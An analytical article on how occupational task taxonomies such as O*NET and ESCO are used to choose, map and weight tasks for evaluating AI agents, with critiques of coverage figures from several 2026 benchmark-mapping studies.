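# Occupational task taxonomies as frameworks for evaluating frontier AI agents

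## What O*NET records and what an evaluation of an AI agent needs

An occupational task taxonomy is an organized list of the jobs in an economy and the tasks that make up each job. The main one in the United States is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database that the Department of Labor funds through a grant to the North Carolina Department of Commerce. Economists use it to study how technology changes work. Since 2025, evaluators of frontier AI agents (the most capable current AI systems, set up to work on their own) have also used it to pick test tasks, check which kinds of work existing tests cover, and turn test scores into claims about whole jobs. In principle, such a taxonomy could also help evaluators notice when AI systems are getting close to doing dangerous things unaided.

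In a filing with the White House budget office, O*NET (2024) lists its users as people choosing careers, agencies deciding what training to pay for, schools and employers. The Department of Labor did not build it to evaluate AI agents. A career adviser needs to know roughly what a lawyer does, but someone grading an AI agent's legal work needs to know much more. Most of the difficulties with using O*NET for AI evaluation come from this difference.

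### One occupation and the levels around it

O*NET gives Lawyers the code 23-1011.00 and describes the occupation in 22 one-sentence task statements. Some are short, such as "Supervise legal assistants" and "Represent clients in court or before government agencies". Others combine many activities. One covers preparing, drafting and reviewing legal documents, from wills and leases to patent applications. Another, which begins "Select jurors, argue motions, meet with judges, and question witnesses", covers most of a trial. Some describe mainly mental work, such as "Analyze the probable outcomes of cases, using knowledge of legal precedents".

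O*NET's broadest groups are its 22 job families. The Legal family, for example, contains lawyers and six other occupations. O*NET bases its occupation codes on the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which all federal agencies must use when they collect occupational data, so researchers can join O*NET's task lists to official figures on employment and wages. O*NET also splits some SOC occupations more finely and marks the split with the digits after the decimal point, as in 13-2099.04 for fraud examiners.

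Sources disagree about how many occupations O*NET contains because it has 1,016 occupational titles but gathers data on only 923 of them. The other 93 are military titles and catch-all categories with names ending in "All Other". Either count is correct, but the percentage of occupations a test is said to cover changes by about a tenth depending on which count the evaluator divides by.

O*NET's *Task Statements* file contains 18,838 task statements in release 31.0 (August 2026); papers that used earlier releases report 18,796 or 18,797. Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so if lawyers and paralegals both search public records, O*NET has two separate statements, and the task list itself does not link them.

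A second hierarchy, the work activities, makes that connection. Its top level has 41 general activities, such as getting information, which occur in many occupations. O*NET divides these into 325 intermediate activities and then into more than 2,000 detailed ones. Every detailed activity belongs to one intermediate activity and one general activity, but it can link to many task statements across occupations. The 22 task statements for Lawyers are linked to 14 detailed activities, including "Provide legal advice to clients" and "Supervise activities of other legal personnel". Evaluators can use activities to compare a lawyer's job with a judge's or a claims adjuster's, but higher-level activities give less detail about what a worker would have to produce.

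### How the ratings come about

O*NET gets most of its task ratings by surveying people who do the work. A survey contractor samples workplaces from a commercial list of roughly 18 million US establishments, favoring industries where the occupation is common, and then samples workers within those workplaces. For each occupation, O*NET aims for 20 completed copies of each of three questionnaires and considers stopping once it can count on 15. For small or new occupations, where this would take too long, it recruits experts instead. They must have at least a year in the occupation, five years as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and some contact with the occupation in the past six months. Response rates have been falling, and the program has relied more on experts to compensate. O*NET also lists analysts' ratings, employers' job postings and machine learning among the sources for the database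 as a whole.

The workplace sample only has to come from industries and size classes that employ at least half of an occupation's workers. The program tested this threshold on 18 randomly chosen occupations by cutting coverage from 80 percent or more to 50 percent. The estimates showed no systematic change, so the averages are probably fine. They may be less reliable for unusual workplaces. In describing its method, the program says the estimates should help users in "distinguishing among occupations" but may miss ways in which the same job differs from one industry to the next.

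O*NET's *Task Ratings* file reports the relevance, importance and frequency of tasks in 911 occupations, with sample sizes, confidence intervals and a flag for imprecise values. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who consider the task part of their job. Importance is an average on a five-point scale. Frequency is a distribution over seven bins, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". O*NET classifies a task as core if its relevance is at least 67 percent and its mean importance is at least 3.0, and as supplemental otherwise.

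The label "supplemental" can mislead, because a task that only some members of an occupation perform is supplemental even if those who perform it consider it vital. In release 29.1, the supplemental tasks for Lawyers included selecting jurors, questioning witnesses and presenting evidence, presumably because many lawyers never try a case. An evaluator who kept only core tasks from that release would have left trial work out of the evaluation.

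None of the three ratings measures how long a task takes. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of barbers, who rate both cutting hair and sterilizing their instruments as highly important but surely spend far more of the day cutting hair. The survey also gives workers little guidance on what importance means. It only asks them to rate a task's importance "for performance of the occupation".

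### Occupations as bundles of tasks

Analyzing jobs through task lists like these comes from labor economics, where David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane popularized it in 2003. Their method, now called the task-based approach, treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks. On this view, a new technology seldom replaces a whole occupation at once. It makes particular tasks cheaper, faster or possible for the first time, and the effect on the occupation is the sum of those changes.

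There is good evidence that the approach reveals changes that job titles hide. Autor, Levy and Murnane found that American work shifted from routine tasks toward analytic and interactive ones between 1960 and 1998. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, this shift happened overwhelmingly within occupations and industries. A study that tracked only how many people held each job would have missed most of it. Economists have since applied the same reasoning to AI, usually through exposure scores. These scores are based on judgments about whether AI could substantially speed up a task, made without testing any system on it.

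Dividing jobs into tasks appeals to evaluators of AI agents because they can't give a system a whole career as a lawyer and grade the result. If a job really is a bundle of tasks, it might be enough to test the system on each task and add up the scores.

### From a task statement to a test

An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by acting repeatedly in an environment and observing the results. An agent asked to prepare a lease might open the client's files, look up the local rules, write a draft, notice that two clauses conflict and fix them. It can do this only because of its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A score always measures the model and harness together, so the same model can fail a legal task with a poor search tool and pass it with a better one.

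A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare AI systems. Its tasks must be task instances, which are concrete cases with their own inputs and expected output. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues distinguish task instances from task statements, using writers as an example. "Write fiction or nonfiction prose" is a task statement, and writing the third chapter of a particular novel is an instance of it.

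O*NET has no instances of its tasks, so the benchmark's makers have to supply everything that turns a statement into a test. For the statement on legal documents, they must choose the kind of document and the jurisdiction, invent a client and a set of facts, decide which tools the agent gets, and define what makes a draft acceptable. A simple residential lease and a contested patent application both fit the statement, and an agent could do one well and fail at the other. "Supervise legal assistants" is even harder to test because it produces no single document to grade, and doing it well takes months and involves other people.

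These choices determine a benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its score is said to measure. If an agent drafts 90 percent of a set of short leases to an expert's satisfaction, that is solid evidence that it can draft short leases from complete instructions, weaker evidence about legal drafting in general, and very weak evidence about lawyers' work as a whole. Giving the test an O*NET label doesn't strengthen the evidence for the broader claims, and it can make the weakness easier to overlook.

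### Four uses, and what each one requires

Evaluators use a taxonomy in four ways, and the same flaw can be harmless in one and fatal in another.

Evaluators can use a taxonomy as a frame, the list from which they choose what to test. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional work products, started from a list of occupations in this way. A list drawn up by someone else keeps evaluators from testing only what they happen to know, which is usually programming. But choosing the final sample from that list still takes a lot of judgment. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers and developers about AI and did not test agents, but it reports each step of its task selection. The researchers began with 18,796 tasks and used an AI model to pick out those that people do on a computer. The model excluded some occupations that plainly belonged,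 including nurses and teachers, so the researchers exempted 427 occupations from the filter by hand. That left 10,131 tasks. They then kept occupations whose workers they could recruit online, took at most ten tasks from each, favoring frequent and AI-exposed ones, and dropped every task that fewer than three participants knew well. The remaining 171 tasks, under one percent of the original list, came from 12 of the 22 job families.

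Filtering like this is acceptable, and some of it is unavoidable. A task list works as a sampling frame if it contains the work in question and if evaluators disclose their filters and limit their conclusions to the work that remains. Evaluators also have to sample twice, first from the task statements and then from the instances of each task. O*NET doesn't help with the second step because it does not record, for example, which legal documents lawyers draft most often or how hard they are to draft.

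The second use of O*NET is as a map on which evaluators locate existing benchmarks. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data and tests for AI developers, did this in *A benchmark map of the US economy*. It had an AI model tag every prompt in 29 benchmarks with the O*NET tasks that seemed to correspond to it, and counted a task as covered once five prompts had its tag. Without the map, it would be hard to see that the benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely touch those of legal secretaries or court clerks. Such a map is trustworthy only if different taggers broadly agree and tagged prompts require the task itself rather than merely sharing its subject. A gap on the map may also mean only that the evaluators left out benchmarks that cover the task. Coverage doesn't measure an agent's ability, since an agent might fail every prompt on a well-covered task.

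Then there are weights, for adding up task scores into a score for an occupation. In symbols,

$$S_o = \sum_t w_{o,t}\, s_t$$

where $s_t$ is the agent's score on task $t$, $w_{o,t}$ is the weight of that task in occupation $o$, and an occupation's weights sum to one. The formula is trivial and everything depends on the weights. Take an occupation with four tasks, and an agent that does two of them perfectly and cannot do the others at all. With equal weights the occupation scores 50 percent. If the two easy tasks fill only a tenth of the working week, weighting by time gives 10 percent. Time is the right weight for a claim about hours of work, but O*NET does not record it, so someone has to estimate it. The sum also needs scores that mean the same thing from task to task, and a score for every task that has any weight. Worst of all, it takes for granted that tasks are separable. A lawyer's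 advice to settle depends on the evidence that the same lawyer gathered earlier, and an agent that does each piece well in isolation may still lose the thread between them.

The last use, as a list of milestones, matters most for safety. Evaluators watch for when agents become able to do specified things. The concern is dangerous autonomy, the ability of an AI system to act with little human help in ways that could cause severe harm or loss of human control. This includes automating AI research. Evaluators want to know beforehand because the precautions take time. A developer may need months to tighten security, build monitoring or decide whether to release a model, and cannot take back a model that others have already copied. Automated AI research would make this worse, since each new system could arrive sooner than the last and leave less time to test it.

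Omissions matter much more for this use than for the other three. If O*NET leaves out a few hundred tasks at random, an average over thousands of tasks hardly changes, but a watch list is useless if it leaves out the one activity that matters. The entries also have to be narrow enough for evaluators to agree on whether an agent has reached them, and early enough on the way to the danger for a warning to be useful. O*NET's method is poorly suited to this because it describes what is typical of an occupation. The few people who train the largest AI models are atypical, and a sample of 20 workers may well include none of them.

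An evaluation also needs a current task list. The U.S. Department of Labor surveys about 200 occupations a year, so covering all 923 takes between four and five years, although O*NET refreshes some parts of every profile annually. In a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), the department asked the public how to modernize O*NET, including how to improve its timeliness and granularity. A four-year-old task list is usually good enough for career advice, but in AI research, where agents now do part of the work that people did a year earlier, it could describe a job that no longer exists in that form.

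## Checks of the task lists against the work people do

A task list alone doesn't show what is missing from it. One way to find out is to ask workers what they do all day and compare their answers with the list. *TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026) did this for six occupations.

### Interviews in six occupations

TaskNet is a procedure for building task lists from interviews. An interview system collects workers' descriptions of their daily work, and software puts each activity into a standard form. The researchers then merge the reports from one occupation into task statements like O*NET's. Analysts at the O*NET Center check the statements, and other people in the occupation rate how relevant and important each one is.

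According to EconoTimes (2026), in *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database*, the 132 workers made 2,726 reports, about 21 each, which the researchers condensed into 202 statements, and another 318 workers supplied 7,923 ratings. The O\*NET analysts accepted all 202 statements, but Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, points out that acceptance doesn't put them in the public database.

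For the same six occupations, O*NET 31.0 has 118 tasks. Of the 202 TaskNet statements, 79 have no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refine an existing entry. TaskNet matched only 75 percent of O*NET's tasks, so about 30 didn't come up in the interviews. Workers may still perform those tasks. With an average of 22 interviews per occupation, a task that one worker in 20 performs has about a one-in-three chance of not coming up. An interview study of lawyers could easily miss jury selection, for example.

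To see which list describes the work better, the researchers compared both with reports from workers whose interviews had not gone into TaskNet. TaskNet covered 89 percent of the tasks in those reports and O*NET covered 79 percent. O*NET does this well despite lacking 39 percent of the TaskNet statements, probably because workers mention the missing tasks less often than the listed ones. If so, O*NET contains most of the common work in these jobs but lacks a good deal of the less common work.

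The ten-point difference probably overstates TaskNet's advantage, because its statements came from the same kind of interview as the reports in the check and tend to share their wording and level of detail. Against employers' job postings, TaskNet covered 72.5 percent of the activities and O*NET 70.2 percent. Postings are an imperfect standard, since employers trying to attract applicants have no reason to list every chore. Still, TaskNet's advantage isn't firmly established if it shrinks from ten points to about two under a different check. Both lists also lacked more than a quarter of the activities in the postings.

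Some of the missing work is new. In a research post that EconoTimes describes, Mercor said AI adoption had created or reshaped five of the 137 tasks whose statements were new or refined. For example, software engineers now design prompts and evaluate AI systems, and people in legal work review AI-generated material. Most of the gap seems to be ordinary work that nobody had written down, or had written down only roughly, so more frequent updates alone would not close it.

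The longer lists also changed estimates of how exposed the six occupations are to AI, raising some and lowering others. An evaluator therefore can't correct for missing tasks by adjusting every estimate in the same direction, and has to find the missing tasks in each occupation.

The study's six occupations show that O*NET's newest release can lack a substantial part of a job, but they are far too few to estimate how much it lacks overall. The study found about 13 missing tasks per occupation, which would come to about 12,000 across 923 occupations, but that total would be unreliable because other occupations may differ from these six. An occupation with very uniform work might have almost no gaps, while one spread across many industries might have more than any of the six.

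Even a complete list would describe an occupation rather than any one person's job. *Work from Home*, which classifies task descriptions from the federal Occupational Requirements Survey, reports meaningful differences in tasks between jobs in the same occupation. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job advertisements, finds that core bookkeeping makes up 68 percent of task mentions in advertisements for the lowest-paid accountants and 49 percent for the highest-paid, where compliance and data analysis make up more of the mentions. Advertisements for the best-paid production workers describe quality documentation and process coordination instead of assembly. An agent that can do bookkeeping could therefore take over much more of one accountant's job than of another's.

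### Old lists and changing jobs

When power looms arrived, weavers kept their job title but spent more time fixing machines and coordinating work across several looms. A task list from before the change would have listed the wrong tasks for the same occupation. *New Frontiers*, a study of how new work emerges, noted that economists had almost no direct measurements of new tasks appearing within occupations.

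Such measurements can easily mislead when they come from comparing old and new official lists. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026), in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, extracted 114,873 task entries for 12,374 detailed occupations from the 1977 edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, O*NET's predecessor, and 20,024 entries for 974 occupations from the 2018 release of O*NET. The fall of about five-sixths in the number of entries does not mean that five-sixths of American work disappeared, because the two systems divide work into occupations very differently and describe it in different styles.

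Matching entries by meaning is difficult because wording changes. The 1977 dictionary has the entry "Counts bananas", and its counterpart in the later list is "Counts or weighs and bundles items". A language model that scores text similarity, with 1 for the closest match, gives this pair a score below 0.6. A simple cutoff would classify counting bananas as a task that has disappeared, although only its description has become more general. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon reviewed close matches by hand to learn how such cases arise, including cases where a broad new statement covers a narrow old one.

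After allowing for this, they found that occupations had come to share more of their tasks. Manual tasks were the most tied to particular occupations in 1977, but by 2018 cognitive tasks were. Tasks that involve dealing with other people had spread across more occupations. Some of the increase in sharing could still come from broader wording, since "counts items" fits more jobs than "counts bananas" does. Comparisons between successive releases of O*NET need the same caution, because a task's wording and the work itself can change independently.

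Job advertisements avoid part of this problem because employers write them when they are hiring. *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2017) used advertisements from 1960 to 2000 to study the decline of routine tasks. It found that changes within occupations accounted for at least as much of the decline as the movement of workers between occupations. This supports Autor, Levy and Murnane's earlier finding with a different kind of evidence, and it means that a fixed task list goes out of date even when the list of occupations is still accurate.

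How fast that happens is less clear. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* uses monthly data from 2022 to 2026, when AI tools spread quickly, and finds that the mix of tasks within surviving occupations did not change on average. Tasks exposed to AI became less common because employers advertised fewer of the jobs that contain them. If that holds elsewhere, a four-year-old list may be less outdated than evaluators fear. But the finding concerns broad categories of task. A lawyer who used to draft contracts and now corrects an AI model's drafts could count as doing the same task throughout, although someone designing a test of an agent would treat drafting and correcting as different tasks.

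Some O*NET profiles are four or five years old, and any last surveyed in early 2022 predate ChatGPT. Evaluators can check the age of the data because O*NET gives each task statement an update date, a source and the number of workers who responded. Few evaluations of agents report these dates, though doing so would take only one extra column. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting ONET Features from the NLx Corpus*, use US job postings to gather the kind of occupational information found in O*NET. This could help identify profiles that need attention before their next survey.

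### Reorganizing the same tasks

A list can contain the right tasks and still be hard to use. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) reorganized O*NET's tasks and work activities into what they call a deep ontology, a formal classification that places each activity in a family tree of similar activities, with a median depth of nine levels.

They had two main complaints about O*NET. Many of its tasks are compounds, such as "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies". Software can order supplies, but storing them is physical work, so a single judgment about whether AI can do this task is bound to be misleading. O*NET also separates similar activities. It puts inspecting equipment under one general work activity, inspecting operational processes under another, and taking equipment apart to inspect it for defects under handling and moving objects. A researcher who wants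 to know whether AI can inspect things has to search all three.

Cai and colleagues used an AI model to split O*NET's 20,950 tasks and work activities into 40,825 pairs of a verb and an object, such as "store supplies". Only 15,989 of the pairs were distinct, because many tasks share the same components. The model then chose a meaning for each verb from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. This separated the "make" in "Make customers feel welcome" from the "make" in making charts. The researchers used WordNet's links between general and specific verbs to build a first version of the tree, then edited it heavily. Its top branches separate acting on information, acting on physical objects, and interacting with other people or activities.

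The tree's purpose is inheritance, meaning that what holds for a general activity should usually hold for the specific activities below it, unless there is evidence against it. If a vision system can inspect equipment for defects, there is some reason to expect that it can inspect shipments too. If inheritance holds, a few well-chosen tests in each branch might be enough for evaluators, who can't test 15,989 activities one by one.

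It is not yet known whether inheritance works well enough for that, and Cai and colleagues leave the test to future work. When they classified 13,275 AI applications by activity, they found applications for only 99 of the 222 detailed activities in one branch concerned with creating information. This may show that abilities don't carry over between neighboring activities, or only that nobody expected to make money from the other 123. A direct test would be to run one agent on several activities from the same branch and see whether its scores are similar.

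Splitting tasks also removes information about how they depend on one another, which the ontology doesn't yet record. For example, a stockroom manager should order only what there is room to store, but that connection is lost once ordering and storing become separate activities. And because the ontology starts from O*NET, it has no way to add the missing work identified in TaskNet's interviews.

By contrast, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, sorted 12,464 O*NET task statements into 18 activities, such as analysis, record-keeping and advising. They wanted labels that benchmark makers could apply consistently and considered O*NET's own detailed activities too fine for this. Two independent reviewers correctly matched all 18 labels to their definitions, although the boundary between record-keeping and carrying out a set procedure was weak. The same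 database can yield 18 activities or 15,989, which suggests there is no natural level of detail for describing work. The right level depends on what the evaluator wants to say about the agent.

### The European alternative

The European Commission's counterpart to O*NET is ESCO, the classification of European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations. *SkillNER* (2021), a study of how to find skills in text, counted six times as many skills and three times as many job profiles in ESCO as in O*NET. This extra detail doesn't make ESCO a better source of test tasks, because ESCO lists what a worker must be able to do, while an O*NET task statement is closer to something the worker does on a given day.

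*The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how much work people in different countries could hand over to AI agents, uses ESCO as a check on O*NET's American origin. It includes 8,229 essential skills and leaves out pure knowledge, which can't be delegated. ESCO is practical for comparing countries because it exists in 28 languages and assigns every occupation to a group in the international occupational classification, whereas researchers who use O*NET abroad need a conversion table. ESCO matters most for agriculture, where O*NET has few tasks.

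O*NET and ESCO also emphasize different kinds of work. *The O*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents*, a web page that presents the 18 activities of Hua and colleagues, applies them to 5,826 ESCO items, and all but 96 fit. This is reassuring about the categories but is weak evidence that O*NET's tasks are complete, because categories as broad as "analysis" and "administration" would fit almost any list of office work. O*NET devotes a larger share of its list to analysis, administration, troubleshooting, inspection and record-keeping, while ESCO devotes more to advising, coordination, design, fabrication and enforcing rules. A benchmark that sampled evenly from ESCO would therefore contain more advising than one that sampled evenly from O*NET, though neither list's proportions measure how much advising people do.

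### Missing, outdated and vague entries

Complaints about task lists often run together three faults that damage an evaluation in different ways.

A missing task can't enter the sample, and a map of benchmarks can't show it as a gap. When Mercor divides the number of tasks that benchmarks cover by O*NET's 18,797, work that O*NET lacks counts neither for nor against the result. In a score for a whole occupation, a missing task has a weight of zero. The possible error is easy to work out if someone can estimate how much time the missing work takes. Let $S$ be the agent's time-weighted score on the listed tasks and $c$ the share of working time that those tasks fill. The score for the whole job then lies between

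$$cS \quad \text{and} \quad cS + (1 - c)$$

depending on whether the agent fails or succeeds at everything unlisted. An agent that scores 80 percent on tasks filling nine-tenths of the week could have a true score anywhere from 72 to 82 percent. The 79 percent coverage that O*NET reached in the TaskNet study can't serve as $c$, because it is a share of reported tasks and not of hours.

Whole occupations can also lack task statements. In *GDPval* (2025), these were mostly catch-all groups in the federal employment statistics, such as "Surgeons, All Other". For the catch-all group of construction workers, *GDPval* used the tasks of segmental pavers and weatherization installers. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work on computers, adds its own workflows where O*NET lacks them or describes them in too little detail. These additions are sensible, but they reintroduce the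 evaluators' own judgment about what work matters, which an outside list was supposed to limit.

An outdated entry causes a different problem, because even a good test with a correct score then measures work that people no longer do. If lawyers mostly review AI drafts, a high score for drafting is weak evidence of how much of their remaining work an agent could take over. Old frequency ratings cause a similar error by giving too much weight to tasks that have become rare. An old list still works for comparing this year's agents with last year's, and a fixed set of tasks is better for that purpose than one that changes between tests.

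When a task statement is vague, two evaluators can write honest tests of it and get opposite results. Hua and colleagues give the example of compiling a table of figures from a set of reports, which might be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit. Writing an assessment of a grant application is harder if the agent has to find the relevant documents in an archive than if somebody has already picked them out. Breaking a compound task into parts doesn't solve this, because a part such as "store supplies" still doesn't specify which supplies, where to store them, or what counts as doing it properly.

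A task statement also doesn't specify what the people who will use the work need from it, so benchmark makers can easily forget to check this. One task in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, requires a script that uploads a file of user records. The task's six tests check that a file in the right format arrives in the right place. Hua and colleagues wrote one script that uploaded invented users and another that scrambled every email address, and both passed. They examined all 25 public tasks in that part of the benchmark and judged that in 13 of them an agent could alter the source data and still pass. They recommend that benchmark makers state the materials, the tools, the agent's role and the required product alongside the activity, then report which parts of the product the score covers. Some official entries, such as O*NET's tasks for computer scientists, are too vague to start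 from, so someone may have to write a new list. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes doing this for AI research.

People who maintain these lists could fairly answer evaluators' criticism by saying that the lists were never meant for testing AI agents. *Course-Skill Atlas* (2024), a study of what US colleges teach, lists career guidance and curriculum development among O*NET's uses, and for these a general statement is often better than a precise one. "Prepare legal documents" is true of lawyers in a village practice and in a multinational firm, while a description detailed enough to test would be false for most of them and would need revising sooner. More complete lists would also be harder to maintain. If every occupation's list grew as much as the six in TaskNet, workers would have to rate more than 30,000 statements instead of 18,838, and O*NET's response rates are already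 falling.

This is a good defense of O*NET, and even *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, which offers a faster alternative, credits it with providing "a vocabulary comparable across occupations". Vague or missing tasks are still a problem for someone testing an agent, so evaluators could keep O*NET's occupation codes, which link to employment and wage data, and write their own current, testable tasks for each occupation.

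## Studies that place existing benchmarks on the occupational map

Even an incomplete task list can help evaluators find work that their tests neglect. Most makers of agent benchmarks wrote their tasks without such a list, so someone else has to match the tasks to occupations afterwards. Two projects did this in 2026 and got very different results, mostly because they counted different things. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) reports that 43 benchmarks cover 56.5 percent of work domains and 85.4 percent of work skills. Mercor reports that 29 benchmarks cover 924 of O*NET's 18,797 tasks, or about 5 percent.

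### How a benchmark task gets its labels

Wang and colleagues included a benchmark if an agent had to act in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and at least some of its tasks resembled real work. Their 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, but two-thirds of those come from three benchmarks, including WebShop, which consists entirely of online shopping. Labeling every task would have been expensive and repetitive, so the researchers drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added little coverage. This gave them 10,288 tasks, about a seventh of the total, with 300 or fewer from most benchmarks.

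They sorted these tasks using two classification trees built from O*NET. The domain tree starts with 23 job families (the usual 22 plus the military) and branches into 743 occupations and 5,806 tasks that involve computer use. For example, one branch goes from Business and Financial Operations to Accountants to preparing adjusting journal entries. The other tree consists of O*NET's work activities, which the researchers call skills. Its four broad categories divide into nine narrower ones and then into the 41 general activities.

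OpenAI's GPT-5 read each task's instructions alongside the trees and listed every path that seemed relevant, so a single task could count in many places. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* describes the paper's worked example, a task with the instruction "Review and validate expense categorization for company transactions". The task belongs to Business and Financial Operations and also to Office and Administrative Support. Doing it involves several activities: looking up the transactions, judging whether each category is right, perhaps asking a colleague about an odd one, and correcting the records.

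GPT-5 found a valid domain for 91.2 percent of the sampled tasks and a valid skill for 95.5 percent. The paper gives two accounts of how people checked these labels. In the main text, two annotators checked 90 randomly chosen tasks, and agreement was 90.9 percent for domains and 89.3 percent for skills. In an appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92 and 93 percent of the time. Many disagreements were about tasks with vague instructions, such as building a music recommendation system, which could be media work or programming.

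On either account, the labels are mostly sensible. But the students were judging labels GPT-5 had already assigned, and people tend to accept plausible suggestions they wouldn't have come up with themselves. The check is also weakest where benchmarks are scarce. Legal work, for example, accounts for so few labels that a random sample of 90 tasks would probably contain at most one legal task.

### What 56.5 percent is a percentage of

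Wang and colleagues define coverage as

$$c(E,T) = \frac{|\varphi(E)|}{|P(T)|}$$

where $E$ is a set of benchmark tasks, $\varphi(E)$ is the set of different paths that the model assigned to them, and $P(T)$ is the set of all paths in tree $T$. A path that 500 tasks share counts once, the same as a path with a single task.

Since the domain tree branches down to 5,806 tasks, this definition suggests a denominator in the thousands. The published figures don't fit that. Every domain percentage in the paper's main table is a whole number of twenty-thirds: the overall 56.5 percent is 13/23, the 47.8 percent for GDPval is 11/23, and the 13.0 percent for SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects, is 3/23. The skill percentages are nearly all forty-firsts, and the overall 85.4 percent is 35/41. Evidently the researchers counted job families and general activities,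 and the occupations and tasks further down the domain tree didn't enter into it. (Three benchmarks have skill figures in ninths, from the middle level of the tree, so those three can't be compared with the other 40.)

"56.5 percent of the domain taxonomy" means that 13 of the 23 job families contained at least one sampled task. GDPval alone covers 11 of them, and the other 42 benchmarks together add only two. The percentage doesn't show which occupations in a family are tested or how many tests there are. The public part of the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, has nine tasks, which cover five job families and seven activities. SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks, covers three families and the same number of activities. The freelance projects are probably more varied, but nine are too few to establish how well an agent works in five job families.

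The number of labels in each family is more informative than the coverage figure, which counts a family with about 60 labels the same as one with 8,622. According to The Decoder, the Computer and Mathematical family has 8,622 of the paper's 19,179 labels, or 45 percent. Management has 1.4 percent, Architecture and Engineering 0.7 percent and Legal 0.3 percent. The total exceeds the number of sampled tasks, presumably because a task gets one label for each family it belongs to. The researchers took similar numbers of tasks from most of the large benchmarks, so these percentages can't be read as shares of all 72,342 tasks.

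The low shares are surprising because so much of this work happens on computers. The paper estimates that 88 percent of management work is digital, as is 71 percent of architecture and engineering work and 70 percent of legal work. These estimates come from another AI model, which classified each O*NET task as either mainly digital or mainly physical. Some tasks, such as settling a quarrel between two employees, are neither. If the model classified such tasks as digital because they involve no lifting or carrying, 88 percent overstates how much of management an agent could do from a computer. Even if only half of management work were digital, the gap in testing would still be large, because management accounts for only 1.4 percent of labels.

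The paper gives the Computer and Mathematical family 7.6 percent of US employment, but the 5.2 million workers in its own chart would be closer to 3 percent of all US jobs. The higher figure may refer to digital work only. The paper also finds that benchmarks concentrate on two activities, getting information and working with computers, which have 3.1 and 2.4 percent of employment when each occupation's workers are counted in proportion to how important the activity is in their job. Both shares are average or a little above, since an equal split among all 41 activities would give each 2.4 percent. The Decoder turned these shares into a headline about agents covering less than five percent of the skills workers need, but they sound small only because employment is divided among so many activities. The better evidence of imbalance is that some activities, such as guiding and motivating subordinates,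 have no benchmark tasks.

It also isn't obvious that the number of tests for an occupation should be proportional to its employment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better programming could speed up other kinds of work, since software can do part of many jobs. An evaluator worried about automated AI research needs many tests of an occupation with very few workers. Proportional testing makes sense for someone who wants to know how useful agents would be across the economy, as Wang and colleagues do.

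### Mercor's finer map

Mercor's map, published in October 2026, uses Wang and colleagues' labeling method but applies it to individual task statements, counting a task as covered if it has at least five prompts. Of 923 occupations, 208 have at least one covered task. Six of the 22 job families have none.

Most tasks in a covered occupation are still untested. The 924 covered tasks are spread over 208 occupations, or between four and five each, while the average O*NET occupation has about 20. The tests may also be less varied than the count of 924 suggests. O*NET repeats similar work under different occupations, and a prompt can have any number of tags, so five prompts about reviewing contracts might count for several occupations at once.

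Mercor combined its tags with AI-generated estimates of how workers divide their time among tasks, and concluded that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. The remaining 10 percent is about twice the share of tasks covered, so the covered tasks take up more working time than average, as one would expect if benchmark makers favor common work in large occupations. But the 90 percent includes the hours of roofers and bus drivers. Software agents can't do most of that work, and a benchmark of computer tasks shouldn't be expected to include it.

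Mercor's results for particular families are compatible with the earlier study, because a few well-placed benchmarks can cover most occupations in a small family and still be a tiny share of all testing. Legal work has 0.3 percent of the labels in Wang and colleagues, while Mercor counts five of the seven legal occupations as covered. That is a higher rate than for Business and Financial Operations (33 of 48) and not far below Computer and Mathematical (29 of 36). Mercor's coverage is lower in Management (21 of 56) and Architecture and Engineering (19 of 56).

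### Unit, threshold and choice of benchmarks

Mercor's data can produce very different coverage figures, depending on how coverage is counted. If six of the 22 job families have no covered occupation, the other 16 have at least one, and someone could truthfully report 73 percent coverage. That is higher than the 57 percent in the earlier study, even though Mercor used fewer benchmarks and a stricter threshold.

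| Study | Entry counted | When it counts as covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | General work activity | At least one sampled task involves it | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| Mercor | Job family | It contains a covered occupation | 16 of 22 (73%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Job family | At least one sampled task falls in it | 13 of 23 (57%) |
| Mercor | Occupation | It contains a covered task | 208 of 923 (23%) |
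| Mercor | Working hours | Workers spend them on covered tasks | About 10% |
| Mercor | Task statement | At least five prompts correspond to it | 924 of 18,797 (5%) |

If no legal benchmark existed and someone published five prompts about drafting leases, coverage of job families would rise by more than four percentage points, coverage of occupations by about a tenth of a point, and coverage of tasks by about five thousandths of a point. With only four prompts, coverage of job families would rise by the same amount under the one-task rule, but neither of Mercor's figures would rise. None of these increases would mean that anyone knew more about how well agents draft leases.

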